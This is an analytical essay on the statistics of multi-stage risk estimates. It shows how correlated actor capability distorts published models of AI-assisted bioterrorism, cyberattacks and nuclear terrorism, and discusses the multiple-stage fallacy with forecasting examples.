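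Kim and Potluri compared their results with ratings by two PhD-level annotators. For one weapon, the method gave a 1.18 per cent chance of success and the annotators gave 16.5 per cent. For another, the figures were 0.82 and 0.5 per cent. Shared capability would make the method's estimate lower than the annotators', as in the first case, but in the second case it was higher. Two cases are not enough to separate the effect of links between steps from mistakes in the step probabilities.

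The paper describes its scores as order-of-magnitude estimates, but argues that they are reliable for assessing safety measures because the score is monotonic, rising when a step becomes easier and falling when one becomes harder. The score therefore moves in the right direction for each measure, but it can rank two measures wrongly. In the two-group example, suppose one measure halves weak actors' chance at the first stage, from 0.1 to 0.05, and another cuts strong actors' chance at that stage from 0.8 to 0.6. Multiplying average rates makes the first measure look better, because it lowers the estimate from 4.9 successes to 3.6, while the second lowers it only to 4.3. In fact, the first prevents about half a success and the second prevents 12.8.

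### When independence is accurate or too high

Multiplying average rates causes little error when one stage is much harder than the rest. If 1 per cent of actors pass the hardest stage and 95 per cent pass each of four others, the product is 0.81 per cent, and correlation between the stages cannot raise the true figure above 1 per cent.

Multiplying the stage figures is also correct if each one is already conditional on passing the earlier stages, even if the analyst doesn't label it that way. An expert estimating the chance of passing a late stage may picture the kind of group that would get that far. Correcting the product for shared capability would then count the same effect twice.

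Multiplying stage probabilities as if they were independent overstates the chance of success when a quality that helps at one stage hurts at another. Strong actors' larger operations, for example, are easier to notice. Mueller notes that a group may choose its members for loyalty over technical skill, which makes the plot harder to detect but less likely to work. He uses this example to introduce the thousandfold allowance in the terrorists' favour, although such a trade-off would lower their chances.

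## The case for judging each stage given success at the earlier ones

An analyst can still multiply the probabilities for each stage if every probability after the first describes only the actors who would have got that far. In the two-group example, multiplying 17, 43 and 71 per cent gives the correct answer of 5.2 per cent. The method needs no correlation estimates, and a reader can redo the calculation as easily as before. The hard part is estimating the 43 and 71 per cent, because experts have usually never met such a group of actors.

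Even a partial adjustment removes most of the error. Suppose an expert realises that the later groups are stronger but moves only halfway from the average rate to the correct one, estimating 30 per cent for the second stage and 44 per cent for the third. The product across all the stages is then 2.3 per cent, which is too low by a factor of 2.3 instead of more than ten.

### A six-factor model of bioterrorism

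Righetti took this approach in a model for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. The model covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to cause an epidemic, defined as one with more than 10,000 deaths. Six factors multiply to give expected deaths per year. Righetti estimates the first four separately for three levels of education, and the figures for science graduates look like this:

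| Factor | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share who could complete the laboratory work | 1% | 11% |
| Share of those who would also pass the operational stages | 26% | 26% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

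"Operational" covers the practical work outside the laboratory, including avoiding detection. The right-hand column describes a future AI system that raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work by 10 percentage points and also helps them write satisfactory attack plans.

With all three education groups included, Righetti estimates the chance of such an epidemic without AI help at 0.15 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, which gives 2,000 expected deaths a year. With AI help and no new safeguards, the chance rises to about 1 per cent and expected deaths to 14,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and made their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 per cent without AI help and 0.6 per cent with it.

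Righetti separates laboratory success from operational success because trials of AI assistance test people in a safe, working laboratory. An analyst who estimated the number of dangerous people directly from a trial result would include many who could do the science but would fail outside that setting.

### The adjustment for operational success

Several readers of an early draft objected that laboratory and operational success were probably strongly correlated, because both depend on ability and persistence. Righetti agreed and redefined the operational factor as the success rate among people who had already succeeded in the laboratory.

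Hardly any of the available evidence described those people. In a database of terrorist attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, 10 of 48 attempts by individuals seeking biological agents (21 per cent) succeeded. The median expert in a survey thought 10 per cent of science graduates could complete one of the practical tasks. Righetti treated this as a lower limit because the question was about any graduate. Of 23 elaborate, high-value heists, 18 (78 per cent) succeeded. Righetti treated this rate as an upper limit because the thieves had more resources than a lone attacker and the cases had probably been selected for success.

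From this and similar evidence, Righetti put the operational rate for novices in general at about 20 per cent. The text then describes a "holistic" increase to 50 per cent for novices who had succeeded in the laboratory, made without adding a correlation parameter to the model.

But the table directly below that passage gives 26 per cent for science graduates, with a range from 10 to 70 per cent. The table in the executive summary gives 33 per cent, labelled as the share who would be caught or stopped, although the model uses it as the share who succeed. In the appendix on operational success, Righetti writes that the discussion already conditions on success in the laboratory, but gives no final figure. The report does not explain why the figures of 26, 33 and 50 per cent differ.

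The published results suggest that Righetti used 26 per cent for the novices' rate, not 50 per cent. Multiplying the central estimates for each education group gives about 98,000 people capable of an attack at 26 per cent and about 170,000 at 50 per cent. The published total of 89,000 is much closer to the lower figure, though it comes from a simulation and need not match a product of central estimates exactly. Righetti may also have derived the 26 from the range instead of judging it separately, because it is the midpoint of 10 and 70 on a logarithmic scale. If the simulation used 26 per cent, the headline results include only a small part of the increase that the text describes.

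The discrepancy makes little difference to the estimate without AI. Using 50 per cent would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to about 0.19 per cent, since most of the risk in that case comes from people with doctorates, whose operational rate is about 65 per cent either way. With AI help, novices account for most of the risk, and the same calculation goes from about 1.1 to 2.0 per cent a year. (Righetti leaves the operational rate unchanged when AI help arrives, on the assumption that two effects roughly cancel. AI improves people's plans, but it also brings less exceptional people through the laboratory stage.)

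Even an increase from 20 to 50 per cent implies a correlation of only 0.075 between the two kinds of success, and an increase to 26 per cent implies a correlation of 0.015. The correlations are small because only 1 per cent of science graduates pass the laboratory stage in this model, so those who pass can differ greatly from other graduates without raising the correlation much.

Righetti's caveat about luck is one reason to limit the adjustment. If every graduate had the same 1 per cent chance of succeeding in the laboratory, 20 per cent would also be the right figure for those who succeeded. But if nearly all the successes went to a few gifted and patient people, even 50 per cent might be too low.

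### Conditioning on the previous step alone

In their cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research group SaferAI, use the chain rule to write the probability of a successful attack, with each step conditional on every earlier one. But they asked their experts for a simpler probability, that of success at a step given a benchmark score and success at the previous step. The score represents the AI system's ability, measured by the hardest task it can solve in a standard set of hacking problems.

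They argue that conditioning each step on only the previous one gives the same overall probability as conditioning it on all the earlier steps, because an attack fails if any step fails. This is correct if nobody can succeed at a step without having passed every step before it. In that case, the attackers who passed step 2 are the same attackers who passed steps 1 and 2, so also conditioning on step 1 doesn't change the probability.

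The two-group example, in which an attack also fails if any stage fails, shows what can go wrong if the expert has a different group in mind. An expert asked about stage 3 might picture everyone who could pass stage 2, whether or not they would have passed stage 1. That group contains 80 strong actors and 90 weak ones, and 43 per cent of them would pass stage 3. The expert's estimates for the three stages would then be 17, 43 and 43 per cent, which multiply to 3.1 per cent. The correct answer is 5.2 per cent. Only 9 of those 90 weak actors would have passed stage 1, so the pass rate among the actors who actually reach stage 3 is 71 per cent.

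The gap grows with the length of the chain. For ten stages with the same two groups, conditioning each stage only on the one before it gives an end-to-end probability of 0.008 per cent, while the true figure is 1.07 per cent.

With these models, experts could easily picture the wrong group of attackers. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers do not always follow the order in the MITRE catalogue, that they may use one tactic several times during an attack, and that the order of terms in the formula need not match the order of events. An expert told only that the attacker has succeeded at one tactic therefore cannot tell which others the attacker has completed. Listing every completed tactic in the question would remove the ambiguity with almost no extra effort.

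Two features of the models reduce the possible error. First, each model covers a single level of attacker, on a five-level scale from hobbyists to the most capable states, so the attackers within a model should differ less than the strong and weak actors in the example. Second, Murray and colleagues note that the benchmark score accounts for some of the correlation between steps. It captures the part that comes from AI, since a more capable system helps at several steps at once. But every attacker in the calculation has the same AI system, so the score doesn't capture whether a patient attacker does better than a careless one at every step.

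### Sampling one expert at a time

Murray and colleagues take all the figures in each simulation run from one expert, which accounts for shared uncertainty but not for differences between attackers.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of success at 30 per cent for each of three steps, and another puts it at 4 per cent. Their average for each step is 17 per cent. If the simulation picks an expert at random for each step, its average for the whole attack is 0.49 per cent. If it picks one expert at random for all three steps in a run, half the runs give 2.7 per cent and half give 0.0064 per cent, for an average of 1.35 per cent.

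The increase comes entirely from doubt about which expert is right, and it would appear even if all attackers were identical. If the experts instead agreed, and both correctly put the average rate in the two-group example at 17 per cent for every stage, each run would give 0.49 per cent. This would be true however the analyst drew the figures, because the simulation does not distinguish strong attackers from weak ones. It would give 5.2 per cent only if the experts replaced 17 per cent at the later stages with 43 and 71 per cent.

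A wide spread of results from such a simulation therefore doesn't show that the analyst has accounted for actor selection. Conversely, two experts can condition perfectly on the earlier stages and still disagree about how capable the attackers were to begin with.

### Counting only the capable groups

Bunn's nuclear terrorism model starts with the number of groups that have decided to attempt nuclear violence and are capable enough to have some chance of success, so much of the selection of actors happens before the chain begins. Bunn thought there were one or two such groups in 2006, and that there had arguably been none until the late 1980s.

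The later factors track the same groups through the remaining stages. The first is the chance that a group obtains a weapon or the material for one, the second is the chance that "the group that acquired the items" can make a working weapon, and the third is the chance that a group with a working weapon decides to deliver it and succeeds. Each definition states its own condition, which makes it hard for an expert to answer for the wrong population. The formula also allows each group and each attempt to have its own probabilities. It multiplies them within each attempt before combining the attempts, which is the correct order when groups differ.

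In the worked example, however, Bunn gave every group a 20 per cent chance of acquisition, a 40 per cent chance of a working weapon and a 70 per cent chance of delivery, so an attempt succeeds 5.6 per cent of the time. With two groups, each making an attempt in about three years out of ten, the chance of an attack is 3.4 per cent a year, or 29 per cent over a decade.

Suppose instead that one group had chances of 30, 60 and 90 per cent at the three steps, and the other had 10, 20 and 50. The averages at each step are the same as Bunn's, but the typical attempt succeeds 8.6 per cent of the time, and the ten-year figure is 43 per cent. An analyst using a single number for each step would need 50 and 86 per cent for the last two, instead of 40 and 70.

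This error is much smaller than the tenfold one in the two-group example because the chain is short, its steps are fairly easy, and Bunn had already left out the hopeless groups. Righetti starts from more than 200 million people, nearly all of whom would fail, so the later factors must account for far more selection. But leaving out the weak groups at the start moves the difficult judgement to Bunn's first number. A reader who doubts that any terrorist group belongs in that number will reject the 29 per cent without disputing any later step.

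### Whether experts can condition well

Some people who tried conditioning for Righetti found it difficult. One reviewer did not know how to condition operational success on laboratory success because the two were "too intertwined". Another warned that someone who handles the science well may be terrible at operational security, which is a reason to make the adjustment smaller. A third doubted that the operational rate was useful to estimate at all, and Righetti records that four others raised the same point.

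Experts can also overlook information they have been given. For one model, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists for 50 estimates each. One specialist, asked how much AI would raise a factor above a stated baseline, gave a number three times lower than the baseline. Another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability. When Murray and colleagues used language models as stand-in experts, the models sometimes estimated less benefit from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said that this system could also solve all the easier ones. None of these mistakes concerns success at an earlier stage, but someone who misses a printed baseline may well miss a condition that appears only in a question's wording.

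A more serious objection is that nobody can check the adjustment. No one has observed the people who would pass the laboratory stage of a real plot, so no data can show whether 50 per cent is a better estimate than 26. Two careful analysts could start from the same average rate, make different adjustments, and have no way to tell which was better. In the GovAI report, most of the adjustment described in the text seems to be missing from the tables.

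Defenders of the method can reply that the assumption is at least stated as a number, whereas the independence assumption is not. A reader who prefers 50 per cent can put it into the model, as in the calculation above, and see that the estimate with AI help nearly doubles.

This reply is only partly right, because a conditional rate doesn't show how much the analyst adjusted it. A reader who sees 26 per cent in a table cannot tell whether it describes all science graduates or only those who succeeded at the earlier stages. Righetti's text is more informative than the tables because it gives both numbers, 20 and 50, and the ratio between them is the assumption about how the stages are linked. Any analyst who sets conditional rates by judgement could publish both rates for every stage.

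Having both numbers also makes it possible to check whether they are consistent. If 80 per cent of actors pass the first stage and 50 per cent of all actors could pass the second, then at most 50 of every 80 who pass the first can also pass the second. The conditional rate therefore cannot be higher than 62.5 per cent, and an expert who answered 70 would have made a mistake. This check is useful mainly when the first stage is easy. If only 1 per cent of actors pass it, and 20 per cent of all actors could pass the second, the conditional rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

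On balance, the objection shows that a conditional estimate is uncertain, but not that the average rate would be better. An analyst who uses the average rate is still assuming that the actors who reached the stage are no different from those who failed. That assumption is rarely the most believable one for a stage as selective as Righetti's laboratory work.

### Wording the question

Righetti warned reviewers in writing about the "multiple-stage fallacy", the tendency of long chains of stages to produce estimates that are too low. Righetti asked them to suppose that only 1 per cent of science graduates would succeed in the laboratory, noted that these people might be very skilled and determined, and advised using a higher operational success rate for them.

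The warning makes the right population vivid, but it also tells the reviewers which way to move. Some traits that help in the laboratory could hurt later. A more neutral question would let the expert decide on the direction:

> Suppose 10,000 science graduates each begin a serious attempt without AI help, and 100 of them complete both the planning and the laboratory work. How would you expect these 100 to differ from the other 9,900? How many of the 100 would pass the remaining stages without being stopped? If someone had handed the finished laboratory work to all 10,000, how many would have passed those stages?

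The question names the starting population and every stage already completed, so an expert cannot mistake the group for everyone who could pass the previous stage. The expert describes the successful people before giving a number. The answer to the last part gives the average rate. Answers of 50 and 2,000 would match the 50 and 20 per cent in Righetti's text. Answers of 20 and 2,000 would mean that the expert sees no link between the laboratory work and what follows.

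To estimate the effect of AI, an analyst has to ask the same questions again about people who have its help. With Righetti's figures, about 1,100 of the 10,000 would then complete the laboratory work, and most of them would have failed without AI.

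## The case for modelling the actors explicitly

An analyst who sets conditional rates by judgement has to set them again whenever the mix of actors changes, for instance when AI brings less able people through the laboratory stage. Modelling the actors avoids this, though it requires the analyst to know something about them. The analyst describes who the actors are and how well each kind would do at every stage, then calculates the conditional rates from that description, as with the 43 and 71 per cent in the two-group example.

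### Separate chains for each group

The simplest model extends the two-group calculation to any number of groups:

end-to-end probability = sum over all groups of (group's share of the actors × its rate at stage 1 × its rate at stage 2 × ...)

Righetti does this for bioterrorism with three education groups, counting only people who could afford the equipment.

| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Science degree | Others |
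|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could complete the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Of those, would pass the operational stages | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Multiplying down each column and adding the results gives a 0.77 per cent chance each year of an attack that gets through both the laboratory and the operational stages. (The report's summary tables instead list a laboratory rate of 0.1 per cent for "others", which hardly changes the total.) One in five such attacks would cause an epidemic, which gives the headline figure of 0.15 per cent a year.

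An analyst who pooled the groups would find that 0.15 per cent of these 220 million people could complete the laboratory work, 26 per cent would pass the operational stages and 0.012 per million would try. Multiplying these averages gives 0.10 per cent a year, which is less than a seventh of the correct figure.

The group sizes rest on fairly good data. To estimate the number of people with doctorates, Righetti multiplied about 2,600 new US graduates a year by 16 years, by 0.6 for the share with enough money and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. This gave roughly 100,000, which Righetti raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. The success rates are much less certain. For science graduates in the laboratory, the 90 per cent range runs from 0.1 to 4 per cent.

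The method treats everyone in a group as alike. Education is a convenient way to sort people because governments count degrees, but Righetti notes that analysts could sort by wealth or initiative instead. Later in the chain, Righetti gives all three groups the same 20 per cent chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. The median expert and the median forecaster who reviewed the model both thought this chance would differ between groups.

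Righetti ran 100,000 simulations to find the range of possible results and, judging by the published ranges, probably drew each quantity independently in every run. For science graduates, the range spans a factor of 4 for the number of people, 40 for laboratory success and 7 for operational success. If all three rose and fell together, the range for their product would span a factor of 1,120. Independent draws from lognormal curves, which are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, would give a factor of about 80. The published range runs from 4,000 to 310,000 capable graduates, a factor of 78.

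Righetti also seems to vary the three groups' numbers independently. The range for all capable people is 23,000 to 405,000, but it would be about 8,000 to 526,000 if the numbers moved together. If the laboratory work is easier than Righetti thinks, it is probably easier for everyone. Leaving out this shared uncertainty makes the range too narrow, but the estimate still accounts for actor selection.

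### Who decides to try

Most of the sevenfold gap between the pooled and separate estimates arises before the first stage, because some groups are more likely to try than others. If everyone were equally likely to try, and the total number of attempts stayed the same, the three separate chains would give 0.12 per cent a year instead of 0.77. If the attempt rates hold for everyone in each group, people with doctorates make up 0.07 per cent of the population, 2 per cent of those who try and 76 per cent of those who try and get through both stages.

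Righetti gives two reasons for the higher attempt rate among people with doctorates: they are more aware that such an attack is possible, and they are more likely to succeed. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1 per cent chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and 20 per cent. Some evidence points the other way, since terrorists in general tend to be less educated and poorer than average.

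The same reasoning applies within a group, but the model does not account for it there. Only about 0.26 per cent of science graduates could pass both stages. If those few were five times as likely to try as other graduates, the expected number of successful attacks from this group would rise fivefold, while the number of attempts would rise by only 1 per cent. An analyst could therefore learn almost nothing about this kind of selection by counting attempts. Righetti suggests that future work could link the attempt rate to the chance of success. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that their cyberattack models also do not link the number of attackers to the probability that an attack succeeds.

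Attackers may also know more about their chances than any analyst does. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of working, and plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. An attacker who can learn nothing more picks B and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If research can reveal in advance whether each plan would work, the attacker finds 28 per cent of the time that neither would, and does not attack. Every attack that takes place then succeeds, although neither plan has become any easier.

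In the two-group example, suppose that actors know how capable they are and only the strong ones start. The expected number of successes falls only slightly, from 52.1 to 51.2, but the success rate per attempt rises from 5 to 51 per cent. An analyst who knew that 100 plots had begun, and estimated their success rate by multiplying the average stage rates for the whole population, would predict 0.5 successes instead of 51.2.

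Brown and Cox also show how pooling attackers can mislead a defender about which kind of attack is easier. Their invented record of past attacks looks like this:

| Attacks that succeeded | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

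Both kinds of attacker succeeded about twice as often with type B as with type A. The pooled success rate in the bottom row is four times as high for type A only because elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who relied on the pooled rates would strengthen defences against type A and push attackers towards the method that works better for them.

Brown and Cox see this as a reason to distrust any single probability that a defender assigns to an attack. They recommend choosing defences that work across the range of things attackers might know. They mention decision trees as one way to represent what an attacker may learn, and do not say that modelling attackers is impossible. Their examples support separating actors by capability, but also show that the analyst may not be able to tell which group is about to act.

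### Persistence within a group

To estimate how long people keep trying, Righetti combined case studies of past plots with the survey of experts and forecasters, and used data on diets and New Year's resolutions as a rough check. Of those who try for one month, 32 per cent continue to three months, 16 per cent to six, 8 per cent to twelve and 4 per cent to twenty-four. About half drop out each time the duration doubles.

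The evidence for this curve is thin and biased in both directions. Many plots in the case studies ended in arrest, so the plotters might otherwise have continued for longer. But people who gave up after a few weeks may never have entered a database.

In the survey, the median estimates of science graduates' chance of laboratory success were 0.8 per cent after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after twelve. Combining these figures with the curve roughly reconstructs the finding that 63 per cent of successes come from people who persist for at least a year. The operational rates in the last column are invented for illustration.

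| Time spent trying | People | Complete the laboratory work | Operational success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 months | 6,800 | 0 (assumed) | 15% |
| 3 to 6 months | 1,600 | 13 | 20% |
| 6 to 12 months | 800 | 28 | 30% |
| 12 months or more | 800 | 56 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 97 | 20% |

People who last a year account for 56 of the 97 successes, or 58 per cent, and people who last at least six months account for 87 per cent. Righetti's figures are 63 and 85 per cent. The result depends heavily on the curve. The share for people who last a year falls to a third at the low end of Righetti's ranges, where 2 per cent of people last that long, and rises to four-fifths at the high end, where 30 per cent do.

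The last column shows that 20 per cent of the 10,000 people would pass the operational stages if all of them reached them. Among the 97 who complete the laboratory work, the rate is 40 per cent, because most of them are unusually persistent. Righetti used judgement to raise the same 20 per cent to 50. The model's increase comes from stated assumptions about how much persistence helps, and a reader can change any of them.

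Righetti uses the curve only to estimate laboratory success, although persistence helps at the operational stages too. The report assumes that all three education groups are equally persistent. The survey found only minor differences between them, though Righetti notes that people with doctorates might keep trying for longer because they expect to succeed. If so, the doctorate group would account for even more of the successes.

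### A capability score that enters every stage

An analyst can combine persistence, skill and money into one capability score and let it affect every stage. A common version gives each actor a result at each stage:

result = √r × capability + √(1 − r) × luck

An actor's result at each stage combines capability and luck, which both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The actor keeps the same capability throughout but draws new luck at each stage, and passes a stage if the result is above its threshold. The correlation between an actor's results at any two stages is r, a number between 0 and 1. Results depend only on luck when r is 0 and only on capability when r is 1.

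For an average stage rate of 17 per cent, the threshold is 0.954. If r is 0.5, an actor of average capability passes a stage 9 per cent of the time, and an actor two standard deviations above average passes 74 per cent of the time. To estimate the end-to-end probability, the analyst draws an actor at random, takes the same actor through every stage, and repeats this many times. Drawing a new actor at each stage would bring back the independence assumption.

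This model needs an average rate for each stage and a value for r. It can also let capability matter more at some stages than at others, or lower the chance of success where stronger groups are easier to detect, but then each stage needs its own weight. Estimating those weights requires data on people who have attempted several stages, or a measure of capability that researchers can compare with success at each stage.

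One score can't describe somebody who is good at science and careless about secrecy, so an analyst who thinks such people are common needs a second score. A pass-or-fail model also leaves out the quality of the work. Murray and colleagues point out that some early steps in a cyberattack almost never fail, but that the quality of their results varies and affects the odds of success in later steps. They leave this link for future models.

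### Joining the stages with a copula

A *copula* is a formula that combines separate probabilities into a joint probability without changing the average rate at any stage. The analyst chooses how strongly the stages are linked and does not have to describe any actors. The most familiar kind, which uses the bell curve, gives exactly the same results as the capability score if every pair of stages has the same positive correlation r. It can also use a different correlation for each pair, but the analyst then has more numbers to estimate.

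In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues recommend adding a shared cause, such as attacker skill, or using a copula if analysts cannot identify one. For simplicity, they did neither in their cyberattack models. They also warn that their experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about an average, not the spread across a population, so their totals are probably too low if a few extreme cases matter most.

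A copula does not explain why the stages are linked. A correlation of 0.5 could reflect differences in skill or a police investigation that disrupts several stages at once, and a new safeguard might affect these two kinds of link differently. As with the beta distribution, matching the link between two stages doesn't determine the result for three. A Gaussian copula fitted to the first two stages of the two-group example, with r at 0.54, gives 42 successes after the third stage, compared with the true 52.

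### Reactor safety and drug development

Nuclear engineers have dealt with linked failures since the 1970s. A reactor may have two pumps so that one can take over if the other breaks. If each fails 1 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.01 per cent of the time. But a flood or a maintenance error can disable both at once. Engineers allow for such *common-cause failures* with a *beta factor* (unrelated to the beta distribution), which is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components. With a beta factor of 0.1, both pumps fail about 0.11 per cent of the time, eleven times as often as if their failures were independent.

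Each stage of an attack is like a safety barrier that fails when the attacker passes. In the two-group example, a beta factor of 0.3 would mean that 30 per cent of the passes at each stage come from actors who are certain to pass every stage. This gives 53 successes over three stages, close to the true 52, but 51 over ten stages, where the true number is about 11. The ten-stage estimate is too high because the beta factor assumes that some actors never fail, whereas even the strong actors in the example fail a fifth of the time at each stage. The beta factor is therefore a quick correction for a short chain but can greatly overstate success in a long one.

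Drug development matches the capability model more closely, because a drug carries the same underlying effect from one trial to the next. Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the assessment of the probability of success in late stage drug development*, estimate the chance that a drug with mid-stage trial results will succeed in its final trials, win approval and work well enough for health systems to pay for it. They update their beliefs about the drug's effect using the mid-stage results, then draw many possible values for its average effect and simulate all the final trials with each value. A drug that is strong in one simulated trial therefore tends to be strong in the others.

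Statisticians at Novartis (2026) described a way to find a conditional rate by simulation. They simulate a drug's whole path, keep only the runs in which it passes an interim check, and count how many of those go on to succeed. The same procedure, applied to attackers, would give the conditional stage rate directly, so experts would not have to imagine the attackers who got that far.

Drug developers, unlike analysts of biological attacks, can also check their starting assumptions against past successes. Novartis sets its starting assumptions about an untested drug so that the predicted success rate matches the industry's record for similar drugs.

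### Whether the correlation is only a guess

Defenders of the independence assumption point out that the correlation in these models is still a guess. Their objection is fair when a model reports a single result from a single correlation. Even in drug development, where data are plentiful, Hampson and colleagues have the analyst supply a fixed number for the correlation between a drug's effects on two outcomes. They also use industry averages for safety problems, partly because the relationship between safety and effectiveness is poorly understood at that point.

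A correlation of zero is also a guess, so analysts do better to report the result for several values. The table gives these results for three stages, each with an average success rate of 17 per cent, using the capability score.

| Correlation r | Average actor's chance at each stage | Chance for an actor two standard deviations above average | Actors per 1,000 who pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|
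| 0 | 17% | 17% | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 37% | 8.8 |
| 0.3 | 13% | 57% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 74% | 38 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 91% | 64 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 106 |

These correlations are between the underlying results, and are larger than the correlations between pass-or-fail outcomes. An r of 0.1 here corresponds to a pass-or-fail correlation of about 0.05.

Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.7 multiplies the estimate by seven, so reporting the whole range may disappoint a reader who wanted one number. The range is still enough for some decisions. If a decision depends on whether more than 10 in 1,000 actors would succeed, the answer is yes for every correlation above about 0.13.

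The middle columns also give experts something more concrete to judge than a correlation. Few people could say whether r is nearer 0.3 or 0.7, but more could say whether somebody in the top 2 or 3 per cent of a population would pass a typical stage about half the time or nine times out of ten, and whether an average person's chance would be one in eight or one in twenty-five. If experts reject both of the probabilities given for a correlation, the analyst can drop that correlation from the range.

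## The case for estimating the outcome without a long chain of stages

Some critics argue that dividing an outcome into many stages gives a low probability for almost any outcome, including ones that later happen. They would therefore not try to repair a long chain with better conditional rates or a model of the actors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, named this problem the *multiple-stage fallacy*, and Righetti warned reviewers about it.

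In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes three mechanisms. The first is failing to condition each stage's probability on success at the earlier stages. Even people who try to condition rarely adjust far enough, because they learn less from imagining a surprise than from seeing one.

People also avoid probabilities near one. Someone who never gives a stage more than 90 per cent can give at most about 35 per cent to an outcome with ten stages and about 12 per cent to one with twenty, however likely the outcome is. Yudkowsky thinks that reading about overconfidence makes this habit worse, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

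Finally, people overlook other routes to the outcome. If it can happen without one of the listed stages, the product of the stage probabilities covers only some of the ways it could happen.

### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50 per cent chance, which made his overall chance about 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 74 per cent. To match that, Silver would have needed to give those two stages something like 90 and 80 per cent, which would have looked overconfident in advance.

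The beta formula shows how much of the gap could come from failing to condition on earlier successes. Suppose an analyst in 2015 had no idea how strong a candidate Trump was, and treated every chance of passing a stage, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. The analyst would still give the first stage 50 per cent. But each success is evidence of strength, so the later stages would get 67, 75, 80, 83 and 86 per cent. The chance of passing all six is then 14 per cent, and the chance of passing the last two after the first four is 71 per cent, close to the market's figure. There was only one candidate, so the link between stages comes from shared uncertainty about his strength, not from actor selection.

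The close match is partly luck. Bettors in March could see polls and count delegates, so they knew much more than that Trump had passed four stages. We also can't tell from a single nomination that 2 per cent was too low, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting figure might not have been crazy. Silver later suggested 10 to 12 per cent, according to Wang's *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016).

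Silver had moved away from the six stages well before March. Fortune (2016) reported that in early January he gave Trump a 12 or 13 per cent chance. Four stages remained then, and a 50 per cent chance of surviving each would have given Trump about 6 per cent.

The role of other routes is less clear. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article on the same argument, notes that the sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never happened because Trump had already won enough delegates. Yudkowsky did not think other routes had mattered much in this case.

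### Whether the stages are to blame

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that the probability of each step was conditional on the earlier ones. For example, Kaufman thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap computers. Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to take several imagined surprises into account at once, and considered this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

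Kaufman still defended the general approach, citing businesses that estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website and then buying something. They multiply the rates for each step, which Kaufman says works much better than guessing the total. The chain works here, but these businesses can measure conditional rates by counting the people who reach each step, which analysts of rare attacks cannot do.

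The chain rule is true for any number of stages, so having many stages cannot by itself make an estimate wrong. The estimator can get the numbers wrong by failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones or by avoiding high probabilities, and can also leave a route out of the list of stages. A critic who calls the whole method a fallacy can reject an estimate without finding any of these mistakes in it.

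One view is that ignoring correlation between stages causes more error than people usually say, and leaving out alternative routes causes less. A forecaster who has been surprised three times should doubt the general outlook behind all three forecasts, and so revise the fourth as well. Alternative routes often add little to the probability, because the outcome would seldom happen without most of the listed stages.

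In a review, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the chance that misaligned AI will destroy humanity or take control from it by multiplying five probabilities of 90, 30, 30, 40 and 80 per cent, which gives 2.6 per cent. The blogger said that each figure was conditional on the earlier ones. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that calling the figures conditional does not make them so, and noted that the blogger had also recommended taking an "outside view" of each step separately. Harms also said that the chain left out a route in which people deliberately misuse an AI that does what they want. Bentham's Bulldog had given that route an 8 per cent chance elsewhere in the review, about three times the figure for the whole chain.

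### The opposite error in adding up routes

An analyst who lists many ways for something to happen and treats them as independent can overestimate its probability. In the two-group example, this error comes from shared capability, which also makes the product of average stage success rates too low. Suppose that each actor can try three routes through a single stage, with the usual chances on each route of 0.8 for strong actors and 0.1 for weak ones. Treating the routes as independent at the average rate of 17 per cent gives 428 actors out of 1,000 who pass the stage. The correct number is 343, because many of the successes on extra routes go to strong actors who would have passed anyway.

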